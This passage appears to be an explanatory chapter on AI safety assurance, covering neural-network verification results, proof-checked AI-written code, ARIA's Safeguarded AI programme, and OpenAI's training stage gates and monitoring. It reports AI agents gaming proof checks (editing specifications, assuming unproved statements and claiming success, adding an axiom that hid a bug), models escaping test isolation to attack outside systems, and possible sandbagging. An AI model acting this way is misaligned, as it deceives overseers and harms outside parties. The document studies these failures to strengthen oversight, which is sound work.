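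Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for several image classifiers with state-of-the-art certified training. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the label is right and a verifier proved that it stays right throughout the region. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

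| Permitted change in brightness | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks trained to withstand larger changes are much less accurate on unaltered images. A network that mislabels more than 40% of unaltered photographs would be of little use in a car, however good its proofs are. The wide network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but the verifier ran out of time on it more than twice as often. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would be ahead, with 74.6% against 72.6%. Its lower score may therefore reflect the verifier's limits more than a weakness of the network.

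### What verifiers could handle in 2026

At the competition in July 2026, 13 tools attempted 3,373 tasks in the main track. A tool solved a task if it proved the property or found a counterexample within the time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, solved 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%.

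Older verification problems have become much easier to solve. The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took up to several days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The overall scores imply that the winner solved at least some of the 18 tasks on it. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The two leading tools solved 20 of 21 tasks on image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, where only five input values could vary. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters, where all 3,072 input values could vary, the winner solved 80% of tasks. That benchmark excluded the easiest cases.

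Some tasks went beyond local robustness. One required a controller for a simulated drone to be stable, and another required predictions about a power grid to respect its physical limits almost exactly. Another 12 tasks, based on nine control problems, required tools to check a safety certificate over the entire range of possible states, and three tools solved all 12. The competition's new specification format can also describe several networks at once, so developers might use it to require that a new version's outputs stay close to the old version's.

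A verification tool can have bugs even when its method is sound. The competition organisers counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from one tool, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The developer of the tool with 955 found a last-minute bug. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold for it. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

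### The distance to a language model

Size is the more obvious obstacle to verifying a frontier language model in this way. Such models are transformers, and the two transformers that classify images in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters. Their developers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. The Llama model in Afoud and Wu's pilot, which is small by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many parameters. A language model also runs again for every word or piece of a word it writes, and each result becomes part of the next input, so uncertainty would build up over a long reply. The team behind the fourth-placed tool has started to work on large GPT models. Proof reuse can't overcome the size problem, since a speedup of two to four times only helps with networks that verifiers can already handle.

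The other obstacle is that nobody has a formal statement of what the model should do. For an image classifier, a convenient one is that slightly darkening a picture of a cat should not change its label. For the office agent, somebody would have to define, in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs, which complaints count as similar to a given one and which replies are acceptable. The company could perhaps specify that the model must never write out a particular account number, but it has no comparable formula for "does not reveal that Anna is a poor credit risk", because a reply could reveal this in countless ways.

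The competition's one language benchmark uses classifiers that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The benchmark's developers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier tries to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply either.

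Faster verifiers and better training may reduce the first obstacle, but they do not address the second. For now, developers of large models have to rely on behavioural tests of each new version. Formal proof is more practical for the programs a model writes, because people can often state exactly what a program should do.

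## Proof-checked outputs and gatekeepers

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model behaves well, but a model can write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A separate checker examines the proof, and a company uses the program only if the proof passes. The company doesn't have to trust the model, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

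Proof-checking works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Finding the steps can take a long search, but the checker only compares each step with the rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a basic checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for people to inspect.

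### A correct proof of an incomplete specification

Suppose the company asks a model to write a function allow(m), which decides whether the office agent may send the email m after opening the record of customer c. The first specification is

allow(m) = true → to(m) = c or internal(to(m)),

where to(m) is the address in the "To" field and internal is true for company addresses. The model submits

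allow(m) := (to(m) = c) or internal(to(m)).

The proof is a single step. If the function returns true, one of the two conditions holds, which is what the specification requires. But a function that always returns false would also satisfy this specification, and the agent could then never send an email. The company therefore adds the converse, that allow(m) must return true whenever one of the conditions holds. Together, the two requirements determine the function's output for every email.

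The function still breaks the office rule. The agent could address an email to Anna and copy in a stranger, and allow(m) would return true. The proof is correct, but the specification mentions only the "To" field, so the checker had no reason to look at the copy field. The company needs a condition on all recipients:

allow(m) = true ↔ every r in recipients(m) is c or internal.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a comparable mistake in real security software. An AI agent implementing SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections, swapped two inputs in the formula for the session keys. The program passed every proof because nobody had specified the formula. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

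### Building in proved steps

For a larger program, developers split the specification into parts. The email check might use two smaller functions. One, list_recipients(m), must return every address in the email. The other, permitted(r), must return true exactly when r is the customer or a company address. The function allow(m) then applies permitted to every address on the list.

The proof about allow relies on the specifications of the smaller functions, not on their code. If a developer rewrites list_recipients to make it faster, only that function needs a new proof. If the developer changes its specification, for example by letting it skip malformed addresses, the checker must also re-examine allow. These specifications are contracts, and they combine by the same rule as the contracts of other components.

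Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents and this structure to verify an operating system. Each function had separate files for its specification, machine instructions and proof. A fourth file linked its proof to those of the functions it called. This separation let agents work on many functions in parallel. It also protected the specifications, which agents had sometimes changed to make proofs easier when both were in the same file.

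In some cases, repairing proofs after a change still took a long time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the compiled program, in which a small edit to the source code can shift addresses throughout. An agent needed several hours to repair the proofs after each edit. Changes to specifications took longest because many other files depended on those specifications.

### What AI has verified

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested how often language models could write a program with an accepted proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, whereas Lean usually needs more detail from the proof writer. On Dafny tasks that involved only proofs, success had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

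Whole software projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write a project's functions and prove all of its specifications in Lean. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of 43 projects. Many of the missing proofs depended on conditions that several modules had to preserve together. In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. The specifications allowed this because they did not require efficiency.

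Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project shows what agents can do with more time and expert direction. In 102 days, they verified xv6, a small teaching operating system that its developers had not designed for verification. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 per line of code. Claude wrote the proofs, while the researchers planned the approach and designed many of the abstractions. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

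Under the main theorem, if a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages on the screen. The theorem covers every order in which the processors can interleave their work, as well as power failures and restarts. Trying to prove it exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program and two in the formal description of the processor or its translation. However, the theorem is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover non-interference, so one process might still leak data to another.

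Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) indicates the volume of proofs in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

Philipp reports that AI agents wrote a collection of security programs in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification, and that the prover established 49,280 statements about them. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model fees. One of these took roughly six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. This is a single comparison, so the saving is only a rough estimate. For most modules, including SSH,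 the proofs rule out run-time errors such as numerical overflow but do not establish that the results are correct.

### When the model also writes the specification

A high acceptance rate is little evidence that programs are correct if their specifications are empty. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, which is the statement of what a function's result must satisfy. For these programs, the verifier had checked other properties, such as termination, but not whether the answers were right.

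Vempaty and colleagues' method requires each proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. In their simplest example of how this can happen, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a non-negative result. The function returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and the verifier accepts it.

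A specification can also copy a mistake in the program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for programs that did not meet their stated requirements. Only about a quarter of these programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement. Some faulty programs passed verification against their new specifications. In more than half of these cases, and in 82% for GPT-5.5, the specification had followed the faulty code rather than just being too weak.

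Testers can catch weak specifications by checking whether they reject outputs known to be wrong. For example, the answer 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would reveal the problem with the largest-number function. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should swap upper and lower case. Its specification covers only lower-case letters and accepts any capital letter as the result, so it has to cover more inputs and permit fewer outputs.

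Proofs can also reveal some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. They could not have exposed the missing copy field in the email check, because that specification was consistent and easy to satisfy.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

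Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. They call it guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification or bound the probability that it doesn't. In simplified form, the verifier must show that

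P_W(a violates S) ≤ p,

where a is the proposed output, W the world model, S the specification and p the highest acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally decide on the acceptable risk collectively.

A gatekeeper releases an output only if the verifier has established this bound. The runtime layers described earlier mostly check an action against rules about the action and its history, but this gatekeeper also needs a prediction of the action's effects.

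One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a machine synthesises them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen and accept those that could benefit health. For each sequence, the system must verify whether the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. Translating a program from one language to another needs a much simpler world model, which covers the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and to lack certain security flaws.

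Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety they would provide. The scale for world models runs from no model, through a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have fully audited and models derived soundly from physical laws. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete formal account of what people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to sound bounds and proofs that people can read. A strong verifier can't make up for a poor world model, because its bound holds only within that model.

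Small errors in the world model W can also accumulate. Suppose a system is provably safe in W for n steps, and W is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 90%.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (unrelated to the car-testing agent of the same name), set out to build such a gatekeeper. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. Under the plan, researchers would develop the mathematical tools, a non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would try the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

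In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the £18 million.

ARIA later cancelled the next round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA had originally planned to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service, but a gatekeeper protects little if people can get the same abilities without it.

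In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, set out a new programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme would instead help society withstand AI-related dangers, starting with cybersecurity. The planned tools would let many AI agents work on shared models, specifications and proofs, and adding a new fact would not require rechecking everything already stored.

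Ammann cites the precedent of HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build verified security components in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each one. Such attacks complement proofs because they can expose a missing requirement or a false assumption.

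ARIA changed course because AI was progressing quickly and agreement looked unlikely. The change leaves the original claim about powerful general AI largely untested, but neither reason is evidence that gatekeepers can't work.

### Modelling an open-ended world

The most common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write an adequate world model outside narrow settings. For example, whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on who reads it, what they already believe and what happens next. This is also where Jilk's objection applies, that proofs about an agent leave out the hard connection between actions and outcomes.

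Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It could specify a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier would check the system against all of them. This keeps the guarantee sound, but it may leave nothing for the gatekeeper to approve, because if the set contains everything a person might do with a piece of advice, some of those responses will be harmful. The same problem arose with the cleaning robot, where allowing for longer slides left no shield.

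They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm, not just the one that a dangerous plan needs. The system's predictive knowledge may also be spread over billions of weights, in a form that no expert can audit.

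Their third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then dispute them. This is an advantage over informally judging that a system seems safe, though an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

The more persuasive reply is to start with bounded domains, where the necessary world model is much smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted location. In less predictable settings, they recommend monitoring whether observations still fit the model and switching to a trusted backup if they don't. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, so that verification has to cover less time. These measures make the approach more practical, but they don't provide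 a guarantee for a general assistant that millions of people use for different purposes.

### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would have to be paired with a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a simple substitute for that definition may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a system told to minimise reported injuries might discourage people from reporting them.

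They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates give different results. For the office agent, an AI reviewer might compare the two versions of the email rule and find that they differ on the message to Anna with a stranger copied in. A clerk could immediately see which version gives the right answer, without reading a formula. But a model that has seen faulty code sometimes writes a specification that fits it, so the reviewer would probably do better working from the requirement without seeing the code.

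People still have to review the result, which can take a lot of work. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and ARIA is funding tools for auditing them. In the xv6 project, the statement of the most general theorem depends on 6,660 lines of the researchers' definitions, plus outside material such as the description of the processor. That is slightly longer than the kernel, so a reviewer would not save reading by checking the specification instead of the code.

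Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that their crash-recovery theorem had been vacuous for a time. It assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every power failure, so it proved nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

### The checker as the weak point

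If everyone relies on a small checker, a bug in it can undermine many proofs at once. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run the same proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under expert supervision. A bug in the software used to build this kernel could still make it accept a false proof, so the developers also translated the kernel into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

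An agent can also change what the checker has to check, without tampering with the checker itself. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some statements told the prover to assume them and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. An agent on the xv6 project added an axiom that concealed a real bug, and an automatically generated list of the axioms in use exposed it. Dalrymple argues that a trusted kernel is harder to game than ordinary tests because a proof has to cover all cases, but this is true only if the agent can't choose the assumptions.

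Ye and colleagues address this by copying only the parts an agent may edit into a fresh project and rejecting any axiom not on an approved list. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise advises readers to run certain tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. Checks by the agent itself are not enough. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for other programs' answers, and some of the checkers or their surrounding software had serious faults. The agents' own checks had passed in every reported case, but independent reviews and tests found the faults.

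Other assumptions concern the machine that runs the program. Philipp's proofs cover the source code, so a compiler bug could invalidate them, and they don't rule out leaks through the time a calculation takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid relying on the compiler by verifying its output, but they still rely on a formal description of the processor. One of the bugs they found was in that description, which allowed one processor to restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted. They corrected it and compared the description with an emulator, a simulated chip design and a real circuit board, but such comparisons cover only a sample of what the hardware can do.

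## Stage gates during training and release

Developers still have to rely on tests to check the behaviour of a large model itself, as opposed to the programs it writes, but they can start testing long before the model is finished. Training software regularly saves a copy of the network's weights, called a checkpoint, which staff can run and test like a finished model. A developer can also try a training method on a smaller scale first. Such tests become stage gates if the developer decides in advance what evidence it needs before continuing, who judges that evidence, and what happens if it falls short.

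### Why testing at release is too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer's own staff use the model, often long before release. Many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

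An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the first point. Models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A gate at public release would not have applied to it.

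Apollo Research now works inside OpenAI as an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. But *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also describes risks emerging earlier, during development. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work before the final training run because it is less of a burden then.

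### Capability thresholds

A gate needs a rule about which test results matter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
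| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out what safeguards would be enough at Critical, so the rule was to halt further development until it had. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends what to do. Company leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

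Testers can't measure directly whether a model could attack a power grid, so they use simpler tasks as proxies. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model that does badly on these tasks has probably not reached the threshold, but a good result is inconclusive, and OpenAI then turns to experts, attack exercises and outside evaluators. Better tools or instructions might bring out abilities that the testers missed, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

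That last rule rightly favors false alarms over false assurance, as a sound verifier does. But it works only if someone notices that the evidence is inconclusive, and a model that deliberately underperforms could make weak evidence look strong. For such a model, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for either tests that overcome the underperformance or a cautious estimate of the model's true ability.

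### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI applied the rule in August 2026 to Astra, a model still in development. After a few days of tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

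Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed two further steps. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards success, often while the model acts through tools, so it can do damage before training ends. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its isolated environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned run on hold and meanwhile ran smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety concerns.

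The pauses show that a threshold can lead a company to delay its own work, but they were narrower than "halt further development" suggests. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. The framework allows this once OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges adequate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted at the time that the company had given no date for resuming the largest run. OpenAI's announcement also didn't state what result from the smaller runs would be sufficient, so an outsider can't tell whether the evidence eventually met a standard set beforehand.

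### Monitoring while the model trains

OpenAI introduced monitoring that starts with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token it writes. If a classifier detects something suspicious, it passes the case to larger automated investigators, which look at the model's actions, its written reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events.

The stages are necessary because even a classifier that is rarely wrong produces many false alarms at this scale. Suppose models in training produce 10 billion tokens a day and the classifier wrongly flags one token in a million. That makes 10,000 false alarms a day. The later stages have to dismiss nearly all of them before people can review the rest.

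OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is better than waiting for proof of harm, but an agent can still do a great deal in the hour that may pass between detection and the decision to pause.

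Carrying out the decision takes much less time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of the decision, and also stops output if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in September, after a research model gained limited internet access and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

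Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to generate the output it covers. In August, the monitoring requirement covered reinforcement learning and tests with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

### From research to staff use to release

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, and the board committee oversees them. The table follows 日本時事新聞's account.

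| Stage | What OpenAI checks | What it mainly relies on | What failure can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Whether the isolation withstands attacks by its strongest models; all output of frontier models | Isolation and monitoring | Software stops the job; training may halt |
| Staff use | Alignment, ease of monitoring, behaviour on replayed coding work | Alignment, misuse classifiers and monitoring | The model stays in isolation, or staff lose access |
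| Public release | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks, alerts from staff use; outside tests for the most capable models | Alignment, misuse classifiers and later investigation | OpenAI postpones the release |

In the research stage, the model has not completed its safety training, so OpenAI does not rely on it to behave well and keeps training disconnected from the internet. Research can also involve far more agents than ordinary use. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which is too many for anyone to read everything they do.

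Risk probably changes most when staff start using the model, because it can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave, and checks how easy the model is to monitor. For instance, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

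Staff use is also a test. In July 2026, before the new arrangement, a few employees tried a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The model had passed the gate before staff use, but the small number of users limited the consequences.

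Some evidence suggests that the last gate can also delay a model. In court testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board safety committee, said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The committee's members sit on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so this check comes from outside management but within the organisation.

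### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other frontier developers have similar policies on paper. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes their shared commitments to stop development if worrying capabilities appear before safeguards are ready. The policies also set out when tests take place, such as during training, before release and after it.

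Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic held that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A pause gains little if the guardrails work, but a developer can know whether they work only from tests, and the case for a pause is strongest when those tests may be unreliable.

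The companies keep similar discretion over outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the three policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". This wording doesn't require any of them to let an outsider test a particular checkpoint before training continues.

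Competition discourages strict gates, because a developer that stops alone may fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for thresholds that would apply to several companies. Each company would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. The proposal specifies neither the threshold nor what would count as passing.

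### What outside evaluators can see

An evaluator who receives only the model's answers over the internet can't check whether the developer's monitors work or whether staff respond to alerts. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of employees who do the same job.

Charnock and colleagues describe the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This suggests that a gate relying on that system alone would have been weaker than Anthropic thought. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly access important infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of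 the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Evaluators have since gained more access. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff members employee-like access. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want such work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to take serious concerns to the board or, if necessary, a government. Without this, an evaluator who concludes that a model should not have passed a gate can do little beyond reporting it.

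Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that a developer continue development only if it is confident that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during staff use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. Confidence about staff use depends on the quality of the monitoring, since a developer that has detected no attempts may have missed them.

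### Legal duties before release

Some laws now apply to how developers run these gates. California requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves this purpose and also summarises the company's procedures under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which is lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it covers internally used models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around its oversight.

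OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgement. Such a record could be useful at a later gate because it contains the assumptions that need rechecking.

Charnock and colleagues note that the EU code requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and that an Illinois law requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year. An annual audit may reveal that a company ignored one of its gates, but probably months after the model had passed it. UK AISI wants to develop best practice with companies rather than impose requirements.

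The extent to which European law covers the research stage is disputed. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argued the exclusion applied to tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. The argument has some force because the models were in laboratory tests and not in use by customers, but the harm occurred outside the laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest at the stage where models have had the least safety training.

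### From a checkpoint to the final model

Every test at a gate evaluates one set of weights. If training then changes those weights, the test result may no longer hold, and the same is true of a proof about a neural network.

Capabilities may grow between tests, so a developer has to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. Suppose a gate closes when a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the biggest increase between two successive checkpoints so far is 12 percentage points. If the model scores 40%, the developer can continue to the next checkpoint, expecting a score of at most 52%. If it scores 50%, the developer should prepare the safeguards now, because the next score could reach 62%. A 12-point margin is too small if the next increase is larger than any before it, and testing more often reduces that risk only if the ability grows gradually.

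Frequent testing has its own cost. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

assuming that the errors are independent. A company that has to stop an expensive training run after every alarm will be tempted to make the tests less sensitive, and will then miss more real changes.

Later training can also undo an earlier result. A model might learn to respect restrictions, then undergo reinforcement learning on hard tasks where ignoring them earns a reward. OpenAI now applies its alignment methods at more stages of training for its most capable models, which makes sense if good behaviour at one stage may not last. GRAM's removable modules may also lose their separation during later training.

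A developer could pass a gate with one checkpoint and use another. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer should send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and use that checkpoint only for safety tests until a fixed number of days has passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, so the rule would not stop work on the next model. A longer wait would give testers more time, but they would still need to know which problems to look for.

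Smaller training runs can reveal with less compute that a reward encourages cheating or that a monitor doesn't work, but they can't show how a model will use an ability that only the larger version has. If a small model can't find security flaws, its failure to exploit them is no evidence that a larger model wouldn't. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't report how well behaviour in its smaller runs has predicted behaviour in larger ones, so it is hard to say how much assurance the smaller runs added.

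Longer tasks create a similar gap, which may partly explain why OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model. OpenAI observed that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Small risks add up over a long task, as they do for a robot whose shield allows a small risk on every move. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unauthorised action in each hour of work, the risk over 100 hours is about 9.5%.

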